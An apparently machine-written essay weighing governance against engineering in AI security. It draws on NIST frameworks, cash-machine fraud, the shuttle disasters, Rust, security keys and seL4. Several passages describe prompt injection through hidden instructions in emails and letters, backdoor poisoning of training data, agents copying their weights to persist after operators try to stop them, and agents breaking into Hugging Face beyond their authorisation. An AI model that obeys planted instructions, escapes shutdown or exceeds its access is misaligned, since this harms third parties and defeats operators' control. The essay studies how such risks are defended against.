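# Is AI security a matter of governance and institutions, or of engineering?

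## What AI security covers and what is being claimed

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from attack, theft and misuse, and of protecting others from AI systems that act beyond their authorisation. It grew out of computer security and still takes most of its tools from that field, including access control, logging and hiring testers to attack a system before real attackers do. But AI models have weaknesses that ordinary programs lack. When a conventional program leaks customer records, an engineer can usually find the faulty code and patch it, whereas a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from a vast set of learned numbers, with no faulty line of code to correct. The owner of a model that leaks may have to retrain it, restrict what it can access, or accept the risk.

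People disagree about how much of AI security depends on engineering and how much on the organisations that build and run the systems, partly because they do not always mean the same thing by "AI security".

### What there is to protect

AI security first covers data. An attacker can target either the data an AI system learns from or the data it reads once in use. Nguyen's *Securing Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in a language model of any size. The essay cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

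AI security also includes protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. People who discuss weight theft usually have a foreign state in mind as the thief.

Deployed applications are the chatbots, coding assistants and agents that people use. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. A common attack on these applications is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page, to make the system follow them.

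The newest concern is for third parties, meaning people and companies who never chose to deal with an AI system but can be affected when an agent exceeds its authorisation. This happened to the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

US agencies now call this last sort of event a "control incident". On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test agents. It wrote them with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The system is the source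 of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The practices also identify copying model weights as a way for an agent to persist after its operator tries to stop it, so the agent itself, and not only a foreign state, could steal the weights.

The agencies' full term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that the order kept the old legal definition.

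NIST plans to make the same split in its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which can hurt people even when no attacker has breached the system.

### How the term moved

Around 2020, AI security mostly meant adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make a model fail, deceive it, or extract what it has learned. A typical worry was an altered image that a classifier would mislabel. NIST maintains a taxonomy of such attacks, and the draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. Deceiving an agent may do more harm than deceiving a classifier, because an agent can take actions such as sending money.

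The other shift is towards national security, and Britain is the clearest example. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the name of the government body that tests advanced models from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns. It announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

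It is less clear how much changed in substance. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would stay the same. His statement of 24 February, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the mandate of November 2023, which had included social harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted it as a turn towards the use of AI in defence. These accounts can all be partly right, since a team may keep running the same tests while its government stops promising anything beyond them. Concern about runaway systems also remained after the renaming, as Kyle's statement allowed that risks might come from the models themselves as well as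 from malicious users.

Some practitioners with a background in adversarial machine learning dislike where the field is heading. They fear that protecting model weights will draw attention away from other problems. Guarding a developer's weights against a foreign intelligence service does not help a hospital whose chatbot follows a stranger's instructions. What people want to protect also influences which remedies they favor. Secrecy appeals to people who worry about stolen weights, but those who worry about flaws in widely used products will want outsiders to look for those flaws.

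### Controls, governance, practice and transparency

A technical control is a mechanism in software or hardware that prevents, limits or detects an action. Governance means the rules and structures that determine who makes decisions, who is accountable for the outcome and who can stop a project. Institutional practice is what an organisation routinely does, whether or not it is written down. Transparency means giving people outside a team or company the information they need to judge its systems and conduct.

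The October 2026 practices contain an example of each. Restricting an agent to a list of permitted network addresses, behind a monitored gateway, is a technical control. Requiring leadership to be satisfied before a training run starts or resumes is governance. Regular drills are institutional practice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the recommended steps also include notifying the government of an incident, which is transparency, though towards only one outside party.

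Security practice often differs from governance. For example, a company can have an excellent rule about who investigates alerts, but a night shift that ignores the alerts.

### Three strengths of the claim

No one disputes the loose claim that institutions matter to AI security. But some people mean a much stronger claim than others, and the same speaker sometimes switches between versions.

The weakest form of the claim is that institutions are necessary, because good technical controls go unused or decay without competent ones. Nguyen calls AI security "not a narrow technical concern", yet his recommendations include isolating agents from other systems and giving them only the access a task requires, as well as audit trails and central approval of AI tools, which supports the view that both engineering and institutions are needed. Products that stay secure in badly run organisations would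 be evidence against even this weak claim, for instance if the vendor ships safe settings that no customer can undo. Phones that update themselves come close, although they still depend on the vendor's decision to build them that way.

A stronger version of the claim is that institutions matter as much as technical controls. To test this, a researcher would need to compare companies with similar technology but different governance, then companies with similar governance but different technology, to see which difference is more strongly associated with breaches. The claim would fail if governance explained little of the variation in breaches among companies with equal controls.

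The boldest claim is that institutions are now the main limit on security, so an extra hour or pound does more good there than in engineering. A columnist in SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals, comes close to this, writing that organisations rarely struggle because they lack technology and more often because governance has lagged behind what they adopted. The column draws on the writer's own career and gives no figures. Breaches in which a known, affordable remedy had gone unused would support the claim. A run of incidents at well-run organisations would count against it if staff had applied every available control and acted on every alert, and attackers still got in through a weakness nobody knew how to fix.

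Such evidence is hard to sort because the same incident can be described as either an institutional or a technical failure. Somebody decided on almost every technical arrangement, so any technical failure can be blamed on an institution, and any lapse of attention can be blamed on a missing automatic safeguard. It is fairer to ask whether a better-run organisation with the same technology would have avoided the incident, and whether the same organisation would have avoided it with better technology.

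### An email assistant that obeys a stranger

In a hypothetical case, a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, searches shared files and sends replies. An outsider emails an employee and hides in the message an instruction to forward recent contracts to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message, treats the hidden text as a command and sends the contracts.

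This is an attack on a deployed application, and at least five decisions contributed to its success. It would not be a control incident under the October 2026 definitions, because the agencies consider an action to be instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction.

| Decision | What happened in this case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant may read | It could open every shared folder while handling mail from strangers | Both: software enforces the permission, but only the company knows which folders are sensitive |
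| What it may send | It could write to any address without asking the employee | Technical: a limit on recipients, once built in, works the same whoever runs the company |
| Who approved it | A department head turned it on and the security staff never heard of it | Institutional |
| Who reads the logs | The system recorded the transfer and nobody looked for nine days | Both: the record has to exist, and someone has to read it |
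| Who can switch it off | The analyst who noticed had to wait for a manager's permission | Both: there must be a switch, and someone on duty with the authority to use it |

The SC Media columnist lists what information a company makes available to a model as one of the decisions that are not technical. Judging by the first row, this decision seems to be partly technical, because a policy on sensitive folders doesn't protect them until software enforces it.

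An engineer will point to the second row of the table, since a limit on recipients would have kept the contracts inside the company whatever its habits. A manager may answer that the vendor offered such a limit and nobody asked for it. If so, the answer to both questions above is yes, and the case favours neither side. It would favour engineering if no such limit existed, or if the limit made the assistant useless for ordinary work. Nobody at the company chose to have the assistant treat a stranger's text as its user's instructions. Nguyen notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection remains unsolved, so a buyer's approval process can only reduce the damage.

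### What official frameworks already assume

Standards bodies have for some time treated governance and engineering as parts of the same subject. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that the agency is now revising, sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) applies "govern" across the other three, and several of its items are recommendations that an inquiry into the email assistant might also make. Organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems, make executives responsible for decisions about risk, and define who oversees a system. Security testing and monitoring in live use come under "measure".

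NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is older and covers all computing. It dates from 2014 and had five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) until version 2.0 added "govern" as a sixth. Industrial Cyber's *NIST releases CSF 2.0 focused on governance and supply chain security* described the change as a new emphasis on treating cybersecurity as a risk for senior leadership. NIST (2024) drew the functions as a wheel with "govern" at the hub because it informs how an organisation carries out the other five. Even "protect", which sounds like an engineering function, includes staff training as well as access control.

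Later drafts build on that arrangement. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, where the table for "govern" is the longest of the six, at about twenty pages. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page under its new name, the profile is still a draft and the agency is reviewing comments on it. Witte (2026) argues in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft that NIST issued in October, that cybersecurity governance should be central to all risk management.

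The 2024 framework states that the order and size of its functions do not indicate their importance. It lists desirable outcomes but leaves organisations to choose how to achieve them. The frameworks support the claim that institutions are necessary, but they do not compare institutions with technical controls, so they cannot show whether institutions matter as much or more.

Opinion on those stronger claims divides three ways. Some hold that security now depends mainly on institutions, because organisations fail to apply remedies that already exist for many failures. Others reply that engineering still decides whether a system is secure, since no committee can stop an attack that the software permits. A third group wants more secrecy from AI developers, arguing that openness about models and their defences helps thieves and hostile states more than it helps the public.

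## The view that security depends mainly on institutions

In his TechRadar column *The largest AI security risks aren't in code, they're in culture*, Darren Lewis of Plexal, a British innovation company, gives the example of a machine-learning model that passes through three teams. One updates its training data, another adjusts a threshold to cut false alarms, and a third puts it into service without checking how the others configured it. None of these decisions is wrong in itself, but when the model misbehaves, nobody can work out who approved which change.

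Neither he nor the SC Media columnist offers data. People who studied cash machines, space shuttles and government offices provide better support for their view. They argue that the wrong people bear the losses, that organisations mismanage the controls they already have, that standards slip while nothing goes wrong, and that rules arrive too late.

### Who bears the loss

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology does. Anderson was a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, and his main example was cash machine fraud. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud spread. American banks suffered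 much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson writes in *The Threat* that systems fail when one party guards them and another bears the losses.

The problem is worse when the victim is a stranger. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might pay $100 for software to protect their own machines but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon.

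An AI developer has more reason to protect some parties than others. It has a strong reason to guard its model weights, because they are its main commercial asset. Its reason to protect a customer is weaker. If an assistant sends the customer's contracts to a stranger, the customer is harmed by the leak, but the developer is harmed only if the customer leaves or sues. The developer has the least reason to protect third parties. A company that another firm's agents break into, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, has to investigate and repair the damage at its own expense unless the other firm is legally required to pay or chooses to. If Anderson is right, we should expect developers to protect their weights best and third parties worst.

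Customers cannot easily correct this by shopping carefully. Anderson uses an example from the economist George Akerlof, a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000 with only bad cars on offer. A buyer comparing two AI assistants has much the same problem, because a secure assistant and an insecure one look alike until someone attacks them. Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson found that vendors who paid for their own evaluations looked for the most lenient evaluator. He had worked on about half a dozen disputes over products evaluated this way, and the arrangement had not proved satisfactory in any of them.

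The comparison between countries is suggestive, but it covers only a few banking systems, which also differed in other ways. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) says that the American refund rule helped promote technologies such as cryptography and video cameras. Making banks liable therefore worked at least partly by getting them to use better technical controls, which makes its success an odd argument for the view that such controls matter less.

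Anderson's 2001 paper also contains a calculation in which a defender with excellent incentives still loses. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to show itself. Testers will then find about one bug per thousand hours. An attacker who can spare a thousand hours a year finds one. A government defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, which is one per cent of the total, so there is only about a one in a hundred chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and ten per cent, which does not follow from his own rates. The corrected figures make his point stronger.)

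Two of the solutions he considered involve engineering. A new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might remove a whole class of bugs at once, or designers could keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check. He doubted that vendors would keep it small, because doing so would make work harder for the outside developers they needed to attract, so this solution also depends on vendors' incentives.

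The incentives argument explains why companies leave affordable remedies unused, but it is less useful where nobody has a remedy. A developer that had to pay for every successful prompt injection would probably restrict its product, raise the price or withdraw it. Customers might be safer, but the developer still would not know how to stop the attack.

### Controls that nobody uses properly

For his 1993 paper, Anderson investigated how thieves took money from cash machines. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature. The designers of banking systems had prepared for attackers with the skills of a government intelligence agency, but most of the thieves he found had not needed such skills.

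One bank required two people to control unissued cards and PINs until a protégé of the deputy managing director abolished the rule to save money. Losses rose tenfold, and managers who saw the problem kept quiet to protect their careers. Elsewhere, two branch officials were each supposed to type in half of a secret key, but branch managers would hand both halves to the maintenance engineer because they disliked standing around while he worked. The industry also sold security modules, hardened computers that kept keys away from the bank's own programmers. According to salesmen, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had installed them by late 1990. The modules produced warnings when a programmer was experimenting with a live system, but few of the banks that had them bothered to write software to act on the warnings.

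It's hard to know how representative these cases are. Anderson was working as an expert for hundreds of customers who were suing British banks, so many of his cases reached him through people with a complaint. He writes that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, but he gives no count by cause, and the banks kept no central record of complaints from which anyone could have made one. He did get some support from the military side. A senior scientist at the US National Security Agency, who heard him speak in April 1993, said that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation.

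"Implementation", however, includes a lot of engineering. One small institution gave every customer the same PIN because of a programming error. At another bank, the machines treated a telephone card as if it were the last bank card inserted, so a thief who had watched a customer type a PIN could withdraw money from that customer's account. A competent tester might have caught either fault, but a governance committee almost certainly wouldn't have. Anderson himself calls information security "at heart an engineering problem". He found that clever attacks on ciphers and operating systems caused little of the fraud, which is a narrower claim than saying that engineering mattered little.

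Another important limit of the comparison with AI is that companies cannot buy a finished defence against prompt injection, whereas Anderson's banks could have bought helpful products and used them correctly.

### What "now" adds to the claim

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer known for the slogan that security is a process and not a product, has argued along similar lines for more than 25 years. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026), he writes that adding one bit to a key takes the defender very little extra work but doubles the attacker's. Defenders have no such advantage in the rest of computer security, where attack and defence keep overtaking each other. Cryptography also protects nothing until someone writes it into software, runs it on hardware, connects it to a network and gives it to users, and each step adds new vulnerabilities. Schneier concludes that cryptography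 is necessary but not sufficient, and quotes himself saying much the same in 2000 and 2016.

These dates count against the claim that security has only recently come to depend on institutions. If it already depended on them when thieves were copying account numbers from discarded cash machine receipts, AI did not cause that dependence. The SC Media columnist more or less concedes this by calling AI the latest example of an old pattern.

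Anyone who claims that security now depends mainly on institutions has to name a recent change that made them matter more. Schneier suggests one when he writes that AI has shown a superhuman ability to find flaws in software and write attacks on them, and that a similar ability to write patches is probably coming. If attackers need hours instead of weeks, a company that takes a month to approve a patch is in much more danger than it used to be, and its approval process becomes a security problem. But software that patches itself would make institutions matter less, since the company would have fewer decisions to get wrong. Schneier says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will win.

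### How standards slip

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book with popularising the phrase "normalization of deviance", which describes how departures from a standard become ordinary.

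Vaughan later joined the staff of the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Insulating foam had struck Columbia during launch, and foam strikes, like O-ring erosion, were an old problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same sequence in both cases. The design permitted neither erosion nor foam strikes. After the first incident engineers analysed the damage and decided that the shuttle could tolerate it, which set a precedent. When the damage recurred, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Slightly worse damage then became acceptable too, and the engineers' range of experience stretched like "an elastic waistband". In October 2002 a piece of foam bigger than any before it damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed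 the deadline for dealing with the foam to a date after what became Columbia's last flight.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, sees the same process in AI products. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes his argument that vendors treat a model's output as reliable although it may not follow instructions consistently, particularly when an attacker is involved. Letting the model act on untrusted material usually goes well, Rehberger argues, so companies become less careful or drop human approval, and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

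Such reassurance is weak. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Assuming the flights were independent and equally risky, 24 successes rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above roughly one in eight. An AI product will soon have thousands of uneventful uses, but the same calculation does not apply to attacks, because attackers choose when to attack and may ignore a product until it can reach something worth stealing.

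The parallel is loose in some respects. O-ring erosion violated a written specification, but a vendor of AI products may have no specification for how often its model can obey the wrong person, and a vendor can't easily drift from a standard it never had. Willison also worried in December 2025 that no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection had yet caused real economic harm. People who believe in drift would expect such a quiet period before a disaster, but there would also be one if the danger were small.

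The shuttle evidence is also limited, because Vaughan explains two disasters after the fact and does not compare them with programmes that tolerated anomalies for years without harm. The Columbia report does not independently confirm her theory, since she largely wrote its chapter comparing the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

Vaughan's findings also give advocates of governance less support than they may appear to. Willison explains normalization of deviance as organisations ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards. But in *System Effects*, Vaughan reports that NASA's staff followed the rules, and that this helped convince them they had done everything possible for safety. NASA held a formal, adversarial four-tier review, open to all, before each launch. The reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, so they approved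 flights despite eroded O-rings and, later, foam strikes.

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a headquarters safety office but did not give it the authority over other safety staff that the official inquiry had called for. The safety offices at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. A company that adds another approval meeting for its AI agents may likewise gain nothing. The reviewers need their own budget and the means to run their own tests, and someone has to listen when they object.

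### Rules that arrive too late

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) calls its version of the argument "speed asymmetry". An employee can adopt a new AI tool in minutes, while a government body needs months or years to write and implement a rule. The paper opens with a case from Britain, where the Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to enter sensitive official data into generative AI tools. The paper says staff had already been using such tools widely for months.

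Salahuddin and colleagues list ten causes of failure in seven areas of an organisation. One is a "governance vacuum", in which the IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have defined responsibilities, but none covers how front-line staff use AI. Another is "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without approval. The rest include missing purchasing rules, suppliers whose breaches spread to their clients, and security teams with more alerts than they can read. The paper treats speed asymmetry as the condition that makes the other nine worse. It argues that these causes lead to three outcomes: nobody can establish who was responsible, recovery takes too long, and the organisation breaks data law without noticing.

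Very little of this rests on cases. The Cabinet Office warning is an illustration, and the list comes from a review of published work and the writers' judgement. They acknowledge this and leave interviews and case studies for later. The figures they cite come from other people's surveys. For example, the security company UpGuard found in 2025 that over 80 per cent of workers used unapproved AI tools and that 38 per cent had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. This is good evidence that staff ignore or don't know the rules, but not of how often a breach followed.

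A deeper problem is that Salahuddin and colleagues define the failures they study as ones that originate "in governance mechanisms, not in technical controls", so they could not have found that technical controls caused them. Even so, some of their ten causes look at least half technical. For example, they attribute alert fatigue partly to detection tools that raise too many false alarms, and better tools would raise fewer.

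They also compare their list with five governance frameworks and conclude that none deals with shadow AI, speed asymmetry or the governance vacuum in enough practical detail for a public body. Their ratings support this for shadow AI, where all five frameworks get "none". For the other two problems, their summary is harsher than their table, which gives all five frameworks "partial" for the governance vacuum and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "partial" for speed asymmetry. They also say the NIST framework has an "Explain" function, which is not one of its four functions. The comparison is probably best used as a checklist, and someone else needs to check the ratings.

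Speed asymmetry may still be real, but it does not obviously make governance the better remedy. If rules always arrive late, an organisation has good reason to rely on something faster, such as a network filter that stops confidential files from reaching unapproved services. Someone has to decide to install the filter, but it can then block a file as soon as an employee tries to send it. Salahuddin and colleagues themselves include technical controls among their remedies for shadow AI, alongside approved-use policies, training and reporting channels.

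### Accidents as failures of control

Systems safety, the branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex systems, offers a way to combine these arguments. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model in which an accident is a failure of control that may begin at any level, from the legislature down to the machine. Each level limits what the level below may do and depends on reports from below that show whether the limits hold. Control fails when a limit is missing or unenforced, or when the people in charge are wrong about what is happening below them.

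The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces a similar chain of causes in a real case, starting with the White House and Congress, which accepted NASA's ambitious plans and then imposed strict budgets. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, NASA handed more work to contractors and cut the staff who oversaw them. Engineers at the bottom of the chain let flights continue with their analyses of the foam unfinished, because the schedule left no time for a problem that nobody had classified as dangerous.

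The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical hospital that uses an AI agent to read referral letters and book appointments. Someone sends a letter with hidden instructions, and the agent emails part of the patient list to an outside address.

| Level | Limit it should set | Report it needs | How control fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Hospitals must restrict what agents can reach | Incidents and near misses | Hospitals report only what they recognise as a breach |
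| Developer | Customers should not give the agent both strangers' letters and free use of email | Odd behaviour in live use | The warning sits in a manual, and no customer reports back |
| Hospital board | A named manager approves any new access | Unusual or blocked actions | The board sees only how many appointments the agent has booked |
| Booking office | Staff check messages that leave the hospital | The agent's log | Staff stop checking after three quiet months |
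| Software around the model | The agent can write only to approved addresses | The result of each action | Nobody has supplied the list of addresses |

An investigator who looked only at the bottom row of the table would recommend a list of approved addresses. This would be good advice, but the board would still be judging the agent by its bookings, so the next deployment might fail because of a different missing setting. The table also fits the earlier arguments, since the booking office has drifted and the patients whose details leaked had no part in any of these decisions.

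Leveson's model does not rank the levels, so the fact that four of the five rows describe organisations does not mean that organisations carry four-fifths of the responsibility. As with the email assistant, a working limit on recipients alone would have stopped this one message. The model is most useful for finding every place where someone could have intervened, but it doesn't identify which intervention would have been cheapest or most dependable.

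### Whether any of this is particular to AI

A sceptic can reply that these arguments apply to any technology. Anderson wrote about banks and Vaughan about rockets. Schneier (2016) applied Vaughan's idea to ordinary computer security in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, almost ten years before Willison quoted Rehberger. Salahuddin and colleagues compare shadow AI with employees bringing their own phones to work in the early 2010s, before their employers had rules for them. But they consider AI worse because it sends sensitive data to outside companies.

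Much of this is right. A general truth about organisations still applies to those that use AI, and its generality is no reason to ignore it. But it is also not a reason to think that AI needs a new kind of governance. The SC Media columnist recommends against building one, and suggests that companies add questions about AI to their existing reviews of suppliers, software and risk.

The difference most likely to be specific to AI is that some security problems have no known fix. The security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), states in a working draft that nobody knows how to secure agentic AI systems completely, and that the problem arises whenever a system takes in material from a third party. With ordinary software, a company can often install a dangerous feature and patch it later. An agent that reads strangers' letters may never get such a patch, so a hospital that uses one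 has to limit the risk by choosing which records it can open. The people who make that choice can make it well or badly with the same software.

This supports the institutional view more strongly than the general arguments do, but only while engineers lack a dependable defence against hidden instructions. If they found one, the hospital could treat its booking agent much as it treats its payroll system, which also needs competent management but which nobody regards as a new challenge for governance.

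## The view that security is still won by engineering

People who put engineering first would say that most security improvements work like the hoped-for cure for hidden instructions. Someone finds a way to remove a whole class of flaws, and managers have one less danger to manage. The fix protects everyone who uses the product, including people who have never heard of the flaw, while asking people to be careful protects them only when they remember to be.

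The best evidence for this view comes from ordinary software, where engineers have almost eliminated some kinds of flaw.

### Memory errors in Android

A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of the memory its programmer set aside. Suppose it reserves room for 100 characters and then copies in 150 from a malicious file. The extra 50 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and a skilled attacker can choose them so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. Careful programmers check the length first, but an operating system has millions of lines of code, so someone eventually forgets to check.

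Rust, a newer language, makes the check automatic. Its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and a finished program halts if it tries to reach outside the space it reserved. Google now adds about as much new Rust as new C++ to Android, its phone operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that such flaws made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70 per cent. The number of these flaws also fell, so the lower percentage is not just the result of an increase in other bugs.

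Google has found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but even the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.1 per million, roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The Rust code's age is a better objection to the comparison, because researchers have had less time to search newer code. To match the old rate, though, the Rust code would have to contain about 5,000 undiscovered flaws.

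The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4 per cent of the code where programmers may do things the compiler cannot check, for instance to communicate with hardware. Google caught it before release. Another safeguard in Android, which surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that programs cannot access, would have turned an attack into a crash anyway. Google is still trying to get all its partners to use that safeguard.

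Many of Google's Android developers write both Rust and C++, so a difference in culture can't easily explain the result. This is close to a comparison of different technology under the same governance, although the evidence comes from one rich company reporting on its own programme. Rust also saved the developers work, and people need less persuading to adopt a control that makes their job easier. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

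Fixing flaws one at a time looks poor by comparison. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that one of Anthropic's models flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, the projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic (2026) later lowered its totals because many were duplicates, but volunteers still faced far more reports than they could quickly handle.

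### Logins that a fake page cannot steal

On 20 July 2022, 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages within a minute, each linking to an exact copy of the company's login page. According to iTnews' *Twilio phishers went after Cloudflare, but failed*, three employees fell for it. The attackers had built the page to pass on one-time codes, the short-lived numbers many people type after their password, so the attack would have defeated most two-factor logins.

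Cloudflare's staff used physical security keys instead. When someone logs in, the website sends a random challenge and the key signs it, together with the address of the site the browser is visiting. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the attackers get nothing the real site will accept, even if the employee doesn't notice the fake. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) credits the keys and the company's own security products with stopping the attack.

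Training would have been a poor substitute. If each of the 76 people had the same independent 3-in-76 chance of falling for the message, the attack would fool at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If training halved everyone's chance, that figure would fall only to about 78 per cent, and fooling one person may be enough.

A similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications company, at about the same time. HotHardware's *Cloudflare Details How It Thwarted The Same Smishing Attack That Stung Twilio* presumes that Twilio relied on one-time codes. This is a guess from the outcome, so comparing the two companies is less informative than it first appears, and the way the keys work is better evidence.

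### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification goes further than either technique because it aims to show that software has no bugs of the kinds its proof covers. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In July 2009, its developers finished a proof, with every step checked by computer, that the kernel's code does what its specification says and nothing more. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has since found a violation in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, people found defects in every class of unverified code around it, which suggests that the proof, and not just good programming, explains the verified code's record.

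The foundation lists the proof's limits in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors are correct and that the hardware works as described. It doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of code that start the system, or secrets that leak through the timing of operations. In a mailing-list message, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, the Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) points out that formal proofs did not protect anyone from Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, made public in 2018, in which the chips behaved differently from the models people had of them.

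For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixes a critical flaw that let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system. The flaw was in every earlier version and affected some verified configurations. It involved the processor's cache, which the proof assumes the kernel handles correctly, so the proof was valid even though the system could crash.

A proof also cannot correct a bad decision about permissions. seL4 keeps two programs apart only if whoever sets up the system gives neither write access to the other. If a company lets an AI agent read contracts and email strangers, even a perfect kernel will allow it to do both.

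Formal proofs also take a lot of work. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code, and that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A mainstream kernel has about 1,000 times as much code. If its specification were also 1,000 times as long, the proof would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting a system into separate modules reduces the effort, and AI may too. Galois argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that models good at mathematics can make such proofs practical, though Galois is a formal-methods company and would benefit if people believed this.

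For now, engineers mostly prove a small part of a system correct and use it to contain the rest. Heiser reports that seL4 runs in commercial electric cars and has protected autonomous aircraft for years. At a hacking conference in 2021, the organisers invited people to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

### Ordinary controls after the Hugging Face breach

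Some security practitioners drew the same lesson from the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told TechTarget in *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*: "Guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law." Guardrails are the safety measures that AI providers build into their models, such as training them to refuse harmful requests. A clever prompt may get around this training, and in this case OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals for a test. Access control runs in separate software, which checks whether the agent has permission, regardless of its reasons.

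Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rejected the idea that the breach had discredited isolation. He saw "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that nobody seemed to be monitoring. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, who was on a panel with Mogull, said he found no new technique in the attack, according to the SANS Institute's account of the panel, *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. Eric Wallace of OpenAI called the same events "a watershed moment" at a conference in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). Wallace was struck by who carried out the attack, which is compatible with Wright's point about its methods.

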